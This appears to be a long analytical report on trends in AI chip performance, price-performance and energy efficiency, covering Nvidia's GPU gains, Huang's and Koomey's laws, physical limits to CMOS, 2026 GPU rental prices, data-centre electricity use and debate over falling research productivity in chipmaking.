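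Epoch AI's series seems to include gains from shorter number formats after all. It credits the GB300, the chip with the most spending in late 2025, with roughly 200 times the performance of Nvidia's 2016 P100, which is about what the GB300's 4-bit speed implies and far more than its 8-bit speed does. The GB300 is about three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, while the normal ratio is two. At 8 bits, its performance per dollar would be about a third lower, and the average for the last quarter of 2025 nearly a fifth lower. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which makes them look like better value than chips sold at Nvidia's margins, though Nvidia accounts for most of the spending.

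Earlier estimates were lower. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, from 2022, covered 470 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FP32 performance per dollar doubled every two and a half years, a growth rate of about 32 percent a year. For the models that AI researchers typically used, the doubling time was closer to two years. But FP32 performance doesn't reflect most of the benefit of the matrix units that Nvidia began adding in 2017. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, gave a similar rate.

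Estimates of growth in performance per chip differ in the same way. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that FP16 performance grew 36 percent a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimated 62 percent. Del Sozzo's team attributes the difference to studies like Rahman's counting matrix units separately from ordinary arithmetic and giving rarely used chips as much weight as the dominant ones. Both objections seem fair if the aim is to measure what a typical AI company gets from each new chip.

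If the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by 41 to 49 percent a year, the price of a given amount of performance falls by 29 to 33 percent a year. That is two or three times as fast as the best estimates for desktop processors around 2010, but slower than in the late 1990s, when desktop processor prices fell by about 50 percent a year. By this measure, AI chips have recovered much, but not all, of the old pace.

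Better chips also explain only a small part of the growth in AI computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the 24-chip data, performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, while quarterly spending rose 16-fold from $3.8 billion to $60 billion.

### A thousandfold gain in ten years

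Dally's talk breaks down the improvement in Nvidia's GPUs at inference, which means running a trained neural network. The K20X of 2012 peaked at 3.94 trillion operations a second and the H100 at 4,000 trillion, about a thousand times as many. A year later, Dally extended the comparison to the B200 in *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024).

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
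| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× | 3× |
| Larger silicon area | – | 2× |
| Product | 1,000× | 4,800× |

Shorter numbers helped most. To multiply two numbers, a circuit does something like long multiplication, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. On a 45-nanometre process, according to Dally, an FP32 multiplier takes up 7,700 square microns, an FP16 multiplier 1,640, and a multiplier for 8-bit whole numbers 282. About 27 of the 8-bit multipliers therefore fit in the space of one FP32 multiplier. Shorter numbers also use less memory and take less time to move.

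The second gain came from spreading the energy overhead of each instruction over more arithmetic. On a GPU, fetching and decoding an instruction and collecting its inputs takes about 30 picojoules. The table uses Dally's energy figures, also for a 45-nanometre process.

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic energy | Total energy per multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiply-add | 1 | 1.5 pJ | 31.5 pJ |
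| Four multiply-adds, summed | 4 | 6 pJ | 9 pJ |
| Two 4×4 matrices multiplied | 64 | 110 pJ | 2.2 pJ |

The matrix instruction arrived in 2017 with the tensor core, a unit that multiplies two small blocks of numbers and adds a third block to the product in each clock cycle. The matrix instruction uses about 14 times less energy per multiply-add than the single instruction, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

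Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Since 2020 Nvidia's chips have been able to do this when at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero, which doubles the peak speed. Programmers have to prune a network into that pattern first, so many users never get the speedup. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave this doubling out of their main trends.

NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, a company blog post about the talk, attributes only a factor of 2.5 in the thousandfold gain to the move from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre manufacturing. This understates manufacturing's contribution, because the H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 11 times the K20X's 7.1 billion, on a die less than one and a half times as large. The added multipliers are built from these extra transistors. Dividing the thousandfold gain by 11 leaves a factor of about 90 for shorter numbers, better instructions, sparsity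 and faster clocks together.

The headline also compares different kinds of work, FP32 arithmetic on the K20X and 8-bit arithmetic with half the inputs zero on the H100. The H100's peak speed in FP16 without sparsity is about 250 times the K20X figure.

### From the H100 to the B200

The same exercise works for two chips that AI companies use now, Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and its Blackwell-generation B200, launched in 2024. The speeds below are Dally's peak figures, including the doubling for sparsity.

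| | H100 | B200 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 2 | 2× |
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 2.6× |
| Power limit | 700 W | 1,000 W | 1.4× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4 quadrillion | 10 quadrillion | 2.5× |
| Highest peak at any precision | 4 quadrillion (8-bit) | 20 quadrillion (4-bit) | 5× |
| Memory capacity | 94 GB | 192 GB | 2× |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2.4× |

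Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of two in the fivefold gain in highest peak speed, and adding a second die accounts for another factor of two. The remaining factor of 1.25 is about what the 30 percent increase in transistors per die would suggest. The manufacturing process contributed little, since TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same 5-nanometre technology.

Under Dennard scaling, one generation would have raised the number of switching operations per second 2.8-fold with the same area and power. The B200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100, but it uses twice the silicon and 40 percent more power.

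The chip also costs more. Epoch AI calculates that the GB200, the version Nvidia sells with its own CPU, gives about 1.75 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000. Since the GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's performance, this implies a price of about $37,000. Performance per dollar improved, but by much less than the peak speeds suggest.

### Huang's law

Jensen Huang announced a "new law" at Nvidia's 2018 conference, which people soon called Huang's law. According to The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on*, he said that GPUs had sped up molecular simulations 25-fold in five years, while Moore's law gives tenfold. A 25-fold gain in five years is a doubling every 13 months. The tenfold figure matches House's 18-month doubling of performance. Moore's own rule would give a little under sixfold.

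Supporters can point out that the old pace never came from smaller transistors alone. Clock speeds in the 1990s also rose because designers did less work per cycle, and Danowitz and colleagues credited better design and software with about half of the gains in processors since 1985. Shorter number formats and matrix units are the same kind of contribution. Peak FP16 performance per chip grew almost as fast as desktop performance did in the 1990s, and it did so over 18 years, a long time for a supposed one-off gain.

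In his 2024 slides, Dally also suggests that hardware efficiency could improve another tenfold through better sparsity, better number formats and less movement of data, and that more efficient AI models could bring a further ten- to hundredfold gain. He has an interest in this forecast because he works for Nvidia, which sells the chips, but the company has delivered on similar forecasts before.

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to how Huang's law measures progress. It is based on a small set of recent Nvidia chips, and it treats 4-bit operations on the later chips as equivalent to the more precise FP16 operations on earlier ones. They say this produces a rate of improvement nearly double their own estimate, and they consider further cuts in precision implausible.

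Dally's peak figures allow a rough correction. Nvidia's top inference chip of 2018, the Quadro RTX 8000, did 261 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the B200 of 2024 does 20,000 trillion 4-bit ones, about 77 times as many. Shorter numbers, sparsity and the second die each account for a factor of two. Without them, the gain is a little under tenfold in six years, or about 46 percent a year, and some of that came from a large increase in power.

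### Which gains can designers repeat?

The speed gains from using shorter numbers are close to their limit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, and its length can be halved only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1. Those two steps would raise peak speed at most fourfold, compared with the 32-fold gain that Dally credits to number formats since 2012.

Designers can still use the remaining bits better. Dally proposes storing the logarithm of each number. Rounding can change a value by up to 33 percent with ordinary 4-bit whole numbers, but by at most 9 percent with 4-bit logarithms. Multiplication also becomes easier, because the chip only has to add the logarithms. Adding the products is harder, because the chip first has to convert them back from logarithms. Such formats might make 4-bit arithmetic usable for more tasks, but they don't shorten the numbers any further.

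The gain from bigger instructions is also mostly used up. In the matrix instruction of 2017, overhead accounts for 30 of the 140 picojoules, so removing it entirely would allow only about 27 percent more arithmetic for the same energy. Sparsity could provide further gains if networks tolerate more zeros. Designers can keep adding dies for a while, but each one adds to the chip's price and power use, so performance per chip rises far more than performance per dollar.

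In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff of Princeton tested the idea that specialised hardware gives a big gain only once. They used datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to predict how much faster a chip should be given its technology node, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided the actual improvement by the predicted one. The result, which they call the chip specialization return, measures how much better designers used the transistors they had.

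For chips built to mine Bitcoin, performance per unit of area rose 510-fold in about four years. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307 and better design for the remaining factor of 1.7. In graphics, frame rates in five tests drawn from three video games rose four- to sixfold in six years, while design's contribution ranged from a 5% loss to a 44% gain. Switching to a new kind of chip did bring a huge gain, with the best Bitcoin chips about 600,000 times as fast per unit of area as the first processor used for mining. But once specialised chips existed, further progress came almost entirely from manufacturing. A post for SIGARCH, a society for computer architects, described optimization gains as "non-recurring".

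"The Accelerator Wall" argues that the gains from specialised chips will eventually run out. Once transistors stop improving, a specialised chip can improve only through better design, and there are only so many ways to map a fixed calculation onto a fixed number of transistors.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff found an exception in neural networks. Two image-recognition networks became up to 24 times faster over a few years on FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rewire, and better design contributed up to sixfold. They attributed these gains to the field being young and expected them to fade. They projected that such networks would gain only another 2.1- to 3.4-fold by the 5-nanometre node, which they took to be the last.

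That forecast looks too pessimistic for AI as a whole. Manufacturers have moved past 5 nanometres, and the peak speed of Nvidia's GPUs has risen far more than threefold since 2019. But the forecast was for FPGAs running two particular networks, and much of Nvidia's later gain came from using numbers with fewer bits, sparsity and more silicon. The predicted limit also depends on the calculation staying the same. AI researchers keep changing their models, partly to suit the chips, which gives designers new things to optimise. If AI settles on one type of model, as Bitcoin did on one formula, the argument will apply much more strongly.

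*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, gives some evidence that better design can still make chips faster. In its simulations, an AI chip made at the old 12-nanometre node could outperform Nvidia's A100 and H100, which use 7- and 5-nanometre nodes. The chip drops features that GPUs carry for other work, such as FP64 units, and sends data to the parts that need it without waiting for a request. Nobody can confirm the result until a company builds such a chip, but if it holds up, current GPUs are further from the limits of chip performance than their peak speeds suggest.

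### Peak speed and delivered speed

Peak performance is the speed a chip reaches when every multiplier always has numbers to work on. In practice, the numbers have to come from memory chips outside the processor, and the rate at which they arrive, called memory bandwidth, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. In the Nvidia data, the ratio of FP16 performance to memory bandwidth rose by 32.5 percent a year, doubling about every two and a half years.

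An AI chip can spend far longer reading from memory than doing arithmetic. A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes, and the chip needs every weight to produce each token, a word or part of a word. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read the weights at 3.4 terabytes a second, but only 0.07 milliseconds to do the 140 billion operations at its peak 8-bit speed without sparsity. For a single user, it can produce at most about 49 tokens a second, and its multipliers sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. A B200 raises the limit to about 114 tokens a second because its memory is faster, and its extra multipliers make almost no difference.

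Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so they can use each weight they read from memory for all of them. Since 2016, Nvidia has also used high-bandwidth memory, which places stacks of memory chips beside the processor and connects them to it through a very wide interface. Its first GPU with this memory had more than twice the bandwidth of its predecessors. From the previous generation to the B200, bandwidth grew almost as much as 8-bit speed, so the gap between them did not widen much.

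*Defying Moore* estimates how far memory limits the benefit of a new node. It divides a neural network's work into parts limited by arithmetic, memory bandwidth and delays in fetching data, then applies Amdahl's law. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres on a chip of the same size speeds up the arithmetic about 14.5-fold, because 6.7 times as many units fit and each runs 2.2 times as fast. The bandwidth is unchanged, since it depends on the memory chips. For a typical language model, arithmetic accounts for 64 percent of the time, bandwidth for 26 percent and delays for 10 percent. The whole job therefore runs only 2.9 times as fast, whereas three generations of Moore's law would suggest an eightfold speedup.

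Real tests show the same pattern. MLPerf is a standard set of benchmarks that measures how long a system takes to train or run particular neural networks. In one comparison on six of these networks, Nvidia's A100 of 2020 was between 1.2 and 2.2 times as fast as its V100 of 2017, though the A100's peak FP16 speed was 2.5 times as high. The smallest gain was on a recommendation system, which spends most of its time looking up scattered data.

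Better software can also make delivered performance rise faster than peak performance. The A100's peak is 312 trillion FP16 operations a second, according to specifications published by ACM, so the H100's peak is about 3.2 times as high. Dally reports that the H100 trained MLPerf's networks up to 6.7 times as fast as the A100 had in its first results two and a half years earlier. But by then, better software had sped up the A100 itself by as much as 2.5 times. If both maximums come from the same network, the H100 was about 2.7 times as fast as an A100 running the improved software, slightly less than the ratio of their peaks.

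### Buying and renting in 2026

Many AI companies rent their chips by the hour, and rents rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), which draws on a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The chip had not changed, so a dollar of rent bought 28 percent less computing after five months. Until late 2025, most people in the market had expected rents to fall, because the newer Blackwell chips do the same work more cheaply.

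SemiAnalysis gives two main causes. Demand jumped as AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, such as coding agents, began using far more computing. Supply tightened because memory prices soared and server makers raised their prices by even more, which led some operators to delay new data centres. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier.

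Rents were higher still by the autumn, though the figures depend on the kind of deal. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that an index of actual transactions was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. That median came from 36 listings and may include offers that nobody accepted. Neither figure is directly comparable with SemiAnalysis' one-year contract rates.

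Newer chips rose most. Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, tracks the prices that cloud companies post for renting without a contract:

| Chips released | October 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 |
| 2020 to 2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 |
| Before 2020 | $1.77 | $1.06 |

These medians include whatever chips companies listed that month, so part of the rise in the first row may come from a shift towards more powerful chips. The rise still shows that the price of a chip-hour is a poor measure of technology when supply is short.

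A matched-model index of H100 rents would show AI computing becoming more expensive in 2026, just as the official index for desktop processors showed almost no progress while Intel held its list prices steady. The H100's purchase price had been falling, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch's series on performance per dollar ends in December 2025, before server makers raised their prices. The 49 percent annual gain may therefore not have continued into 2026, even though chips kept getting faster.

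## Is computing still becoming more energy-efficient?

Computing is still becoming more energy-efficient. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on its design, its manufacture and how its owner runs it. Computers in general did about 56 percent more work per joule each year from 1946 to 2009, but only about 31 percent more each year after 2000. The energy efficiency of the best AI chips improves by about 40 percent a year. One estimate of the physical limits suggests that efficiency could still rise about 200-fold from the level of a 2022 AI chip, which would take about 16 years at 40 percent a year.

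### Why energy per operation limits speed

A watt is one joule per second, so a chip's speed follows from its efficiency and its power:

operations per second = operations per joule × watts

Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about a quadrillion FP16 operations per second and a power limit of 700 watts, which works out to about 1.4 trillion operations per joule.

With the voltage nearly fixed, each generation cuts the energy per switch only about 1.4-fold, compared with 2.8-fold under Dennard scaling. A chip at its power limit can therefore do only 1.4 times as much switching as its predecessor, however many extra transistors fit on it. To go faster, designers must use fewer switches and shorter wires for each operation, or persuade customers to pay for more power and better cooling.

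### Koomey's law

The number of computations a computer can do per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, as Koomey, Berard and colleagues found in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011). This trend became known as Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher then at Stanford.

The team took most of its speed figures from a history of computing performance by the economist William Nordhaus. For each machine with a measured power draw, they divided the computations it could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. The machines ranged from ENIAC, an early electronic computer announced in 1946, to the PCs and servers of 2009. Within a single recent year, the best and worst machines differed two- or threefold in efficiency, which is small next to the trend's trillionfold gain, or 40 doublings.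 According to slides by Koomey (2010), the fitted line explains 98 percent of the variation.

Computing was becoming more energy-efficient before the microchip was invented. The efficiency of vacuum-tube computers doubled every 1.35 years between 1946 and 1958, because engineers kept making tubes smaller, with less capacitance and lower currents. Dennard scaling can therefore explain only the later part of the trend.

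The 63-year average also hides a slowdown at the end, because nine slow years barely change it. Koomey reanalyzed the 2011 data in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. Newer data from the chipmaker AMD, covering 2008 to 2016, matched this slower trend almost exactly. *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, an article that charts the trend to 2020, gives the same doubling time and estimates that efficiency grew roughly 100-fold per decade before the slowdown and 16-fold after it.

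Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, which he dates to about 2000. The size of the slowdown fits that explanation. Under Dennard scaling, the energy per switch falls 2.8-fold every two years, so efficiency doubles every 1.3 years. If the voltage is fixed, the energy falls only 1.4-fold every two years and efficiency doubles every four years. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years is between the two, as expected if voltage still fell a little and designers found other savings.

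Measurements of single transistors show a similar slowdown. The Shape of Code fitted two lines to the energy a transistor uses to switch. That energy fell by about 40 percent a year at first, halving every 1.3 years, and later by about 20 percent a year, halving every 3.2 years.

### Full load and typical use

Koomey's law describes the energy efficiency of computers at full load, which most of them rarely reach. Koomey and colleagues note that business servers come close to full load only 5 to 15 percent of the time, and PCs even less. For such machines, the power they draw while idle matters more than their efficiency at full load.

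A server can do much less work per joule when it is lightly loaded. SPEC (2026), the benchmark organisation, lists a recent Dell server with two Intel Xeon 6980P processors that draws 1,185 watts at full load and 241 watts when idle. At full load it does about 26,500 test operations per joule. If its power rises linearly between idle and full load, it draws about 335 watts at 10 percent load and does about 9,300 operations per joule, roughly a third as many.

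Designers can reduce idle power without better transistors, for example with clock gating. Koomey and Sam Naffziger of AMD found that efficiency in typical use improved faster than efficiency at full load between 2008 and 2016. AMD supplied the newer data and sells the chips, but the finding is plausible because idle power had been easy to reduce. Once a machine draws almost no power while idle, most of its energy goes to computation, and further gains depend on the slower improvement at full load.

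Less of this kind of saving is possible with AI chips, because their owners have a strong reason to keep them busy. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates that running an H100 at full power for five years costs about $3,000 at US industrial electricity prices, while the chip itself costs about $30,000.

### The trend in AI chips

The most efficient AI chips have doubled their FP16 operations per joule about every two years, according to *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, Epoch AI, 2024). The most efficient chip in that comparison was Meta's MTIA, which performs up to 2.1 trillion operations per joule, 50 percent more than the H100.

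Nvidia's next generation was a little below the trend. The B200 of 2024 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as the H100 on 1.43 times the power. That makes it 1.75 times as efficient after two years, a gain of 32 percent a year. Comparing 4-bit operations on the B200 with 8-bit ones on the H100 doubles the ratio to 3.5, but only because the numbers are half as long.

Over a longer period the growth looks faster. In data that Del Sozzo and colleagues collected, the FP16 speed of each year's fastest Nvidia GPU grew by 69 percent a year from 2007 to 2025, while the power rating of the company's top chip grew by about 11 percent a year. These rates imply that operations per joule grew by about 52 percent a year. Much of that growth came from matrix units and 16-bit arithmetic, which Nvidia could introduce only once.

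Koomey's MIT processor database should allow a better test because it covers both CPUs and GPUs. Koomey planned to release it officially in November 2026, but the chart he published in October shows only transistor counts.

Progress has been much slower for scientific computing, which needs FP64. TOP500's Green500 list ranks supercomputers by the FP64 operations they do per joule on a standard test. The French system Kairos ranked first in June 2026, with 73 billion operations per joule (TOP500, 2026). The next two systems have the same design, and all three use Nvidia's GH200 chip. A GH200 system also led the November 2024 list, its second time at the top (TOP500, 2024). *Nvidia's green500 dominance continues as France's Kairos super takes efficiency title* (2025), a news report on the 2025 list, linked the falling FP64 performance of Nvidia's newer chips to doubts about whether the company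 will keep its lead.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

At its peak, an H100 uses about 0.7 picojoules for each FP16 operation. Ho and colleagues put the arithmetic itself at about 0.15 picojoules, so roughly four-fifths of the energy goes on other things, such as handling instructions and moving numbers around the chip. Their estimates for moving data give these costs for one 16-bit number:

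| Task | Energy per bit | Energy for 16 bits | Compared with one FP16 operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP16 operation | – | 0.15 pJ | 1× |
| Send a number across the chip | 0.6 pJ | 9.6 pJ | 64× |
| Read a number from main memory | about 5 pJ | 80 pJ | about 530× |
| Send a number to another chip | 1–10 pJ | 16–160 pJ | about 110–1,100× |

If an H100 had to read one new number from memory for every operation, the reads alone would use about 80 kilowatts. In practice, its memory can deliver at most 3.4 terabytes a second, which uses about 136 watts at 5 picojoules per bit, or about a fifth of the chip's power limit.

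Serving many users at once, which AI companies do to get round slow memory, also saves energy. For the earlier example of a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, reading the weights takes 2.8 joules per token, while the arithmetic takes only about 0.02 joules, even at the FP16 rate. If the chip serves 100 users with each pass through the weights, the reading cost falls to 0.028 joules per token, close to the cost of the arithmetic. (Each user's own stored data adds to this.)

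Smaller transistors don't solve the problem, because the energy goes into charging wires. Ho and colleagues found that the capacitance of on-chip wires stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Raising a one-centimetre wire to 0.7 volts therefore draws about 1 picojoule from the supply, whatever the size of the transistors at its ends. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires accounted for about half of switching power, and they think the share has since grown. The main remedy is to move data shorter distances or less often, by placing memory next to the processor or reusing each number many times before fetching another.

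### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum for the energy of some operations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. Before the erasure the bit could be a 0 or a 1, and afterwards it is always a 0. The number of possible states has halved, which lowers the entropy of the memory by kB × ln 2, where kB is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings have to take up at least that much entropy as heat:

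minimum energy = kB × T × ln 2

At 300 kelvin (27°C), this minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹, which leaves out the logarithm, but the difference is negligible in such a rough estimate. They estimate that switching a real CMOS gate takes 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules, so even the most efficient gates use about 35,000 times the minimum.

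A chip could not work at the minimum, because heat would corrupt its data. The chance that thermal motion carries a bit over an energy barrier E is roughly exp(−E ÷ (kB × T)), which is one half when E is kB × T × ln 2.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If each transistor has one chance per cycle to flip by accident, keeping the whole chip to about one such error a year requires an energy barrier of about 64 × kB × T, or 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is about 90 times Landauer's limit, and it includes only the energy for a single reliable switch, not for the rest of the circuit.

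### How much room is left for CMOS?

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient a CMOS chip could become if designers optimised it entirely for energy. They counted the energy of switching transistors and the energy of charging wires for one 4-bit operation:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They gave each quantity a range, assumed one wire per switch, and drew random values from the ranges many times.

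| Quantity | Typical today | Range at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 10⁻¹⁶ J or more | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | – | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance | 2 pF/cm | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm |
| Wire length per transistor | about 240 nm | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Supply voltage | about 0.7 V | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The number of transistor switches per operation is hard to estimate because it depends on how much a chip does besides arithmetic. A bare 4-bit multiplier needs about 300 transistors, so if a tenth of them switch each time, a multiplication takes about 30 switches. Real chips have far more overhead. A bare 16-bit multiplier would need about 4,800 transistors, while the H100 has about 148,000 for every FP16 operation it does per cycle.

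The typical result was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Because the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, dividing by 16 gives the FP16 equivalent, about 2.9 × 10¹⁴, which is 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the central estimate around 2038, a 40-fold gain around 2033, and a 1,000-fold gain around 2043.

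The B200 has already achieved some of this possible improvement. At FP16, about a 118-fold improvement remains. If the comparison uses 4-bit operations on both sides, the B200 performs about 10 trillion per joule, and about a 470-fold improvement remains. The estimates differ because halving the length of the numbers only about doubles the speed of real chips, while the team's conversion assumes a fourfold gain.

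Several of the assumptions look optimistic. Supply voltage matters a lot because charging wires takes 36 times as much energy at 0.6 volts as at 0.1. With the other quantities in the middle of their ranges, a 0.6-volt supply lowers the maximum efficiency about 3.6-fold compared with a mid-range 0.24 volts. A voltage as low as 0.24 also makes chips very slow, so doing the same work in the same time would take many more of them. The team knew of the objections to such low voltages, and cites one study that finds energy use is lowest at around 0.2 volts and another that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts.

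The model also leaves out leakage. The team cites measurements of FinFETs that imply a leakage of about 0.01 watts for a chip the size of an H100. The same method gives 520 watts for older flat transistors. If FinFETs cut leakage only tenfold, as Wingard estimated, such a chip would still lose about 50 watts. The model also counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit, though reading from memory uses hundreds of times as much energy as the arithmetic.

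There are also reasons to expect a gain of more than 207-fold, because the estimate covers only digital chips that throw away the charge on a wire each time it returns to 0. Reversible or "adiabatic" circuits would charge wires gradually and recover most of that energy, and Landauer's limit does not apply to a computation that erases no information. The estimate excludes these circuits because they are very hard to build in CMOS. It also excludes optical and analogue computing and chips that calculate inside their memory.

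Earlier estimates of the distance to the limit were far larger. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that computers could in theory become 10¹¹ times as efficient as they were then. Koomey and colleagues estimated that efficiency had improved 40,000-fold by 2009, which would have left a factor of 2.5 million. Ho and colleagues' estimate is more useful for forecasting the next 20 years because they considered what could be built on the present pattern of transistors and wires, whereas Feynman considered what electrons could do in principle.

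### Efficiency and electricity use

Better efficiency has not reduced the total electricity that computers use. In the PC era, the speed of a PC doubled every 1.50 years and its efficiency every 1.52 years, so the power a PC used at full load hardly changed. Meanwhile, the number of PCs in use grew from about 2 million in 1980 to 1.2 billion in 2008.

AI is following the same course at a faster pace. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA), the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Chips that improve by 40 percent a year account for a factor of 1.4, so the remaining factor of about seven must come from better software, smaller models and fuller use of the hardware. But the IEA finds that tasks such as generating video, or letting a model reason at length, can take hundreds or thousands of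 times as much energy as a simple text answer. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024, and use by those built for AI rose by 50 percent.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the chips' energy efficiency improves 1.4-fold a year, the electrical power needed to run each quarter's new chips still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

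The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, twice the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). That is growth of about 15 percent a year, slightly less than in 2025, despite much higher spending. Slides from the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attribute the slower growth to bottlenecks, including grid connections, transformers, gas turbines, memory chips and advanced packaging. At a site that cannot get a larger grid connection or its own generators, the formula for a single chip applies to the whole building, so the owner can do more computing there only by getting more operations out of each joule.

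## What does continued progress cost, and does the wider economy feel a slowdown?

Chipmakers have kept up their progress by spending much more on research and factories, and only three companies still make the most advanced logic chips. It is less clear whether slower progress in computing has held back the wider economy. The price of computing fell more slowly after the mid-2000s, about when productivity growth slowed in many rich countries, but economists disagree about how closely the two slowdowns are connected.

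### Counting the research effort

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that it takes more than 18 times as many researchers to double the density of computer chips as it did in the early 1970s. They start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many models of economic growth assume that research productivity is constant, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth rate forever. If the growth rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 18.

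In an earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) reached the count by dividing the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of such people the money could have hired. Large firms also do research unrelated to chips, so the team used patents to estimate the relevant share. About 75 percent of Intel's patents were for semiconductors in 1970, but only 8 percent in 2010.

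| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate: all research by chip firms, part of that by conglomerates | 18× |
| Every firm's research, scaled by its share of chip patents | 8× |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and newer memory firms | 11× |
| Main estimate, with half weight for conglomerates and newer memory firms | 26× |
| Intel alone, scaled by its share of chip patents | 347× |

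The Intel figure mostly reflects the company's growth from a start-up that did only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971. In the main estimate, research effort doubles about every ten years. Spending in dollars has to rise faster because researchers' pay also goes up.

The calculation assumes that transistor counts doubled every two years throughout. The team calls this density, but its data are transistors per chip, which also rise when chips get bigger. Intel's own figures imply that density doubled only about every three years from 2002 to 2012. At that pace, research productivity would have fallen about 27-fold by the end of the period.

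### Does the finding survive its critics?

One objection in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies, 2021) is to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under their definition, a constant flow of ideas produces constant percentage growth. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, because the number of transistors added each year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* similarly argues that a doubling now adds millions of times more density than one did in 1970, so it is no surprise that it takes more people.

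Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and say a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The lack of a natural unit is a good objection to their title, but it matters less for the debate over computing progress, because Moore's law is itself a claim about percentage growth, and buyers also care about percentage changes, such as the yearly fall in the price of a chip.

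The other objection is to the figure of 18. Guzey and colleagues reduce it in four steps:

| Adjustment | Rise in effort after it |
|---|---|
| Leave out research that is not about semiconductors | 8× |
| Assume half of the remaining research is about other devices, such as solar cells and sensors | 4× |
| Assume the average researcher now produces a quarter as many ideas, because the most talented people moved to software | 1× |
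| Assume older, more bureaucratic firms make researchers half as productive | 0.5× |

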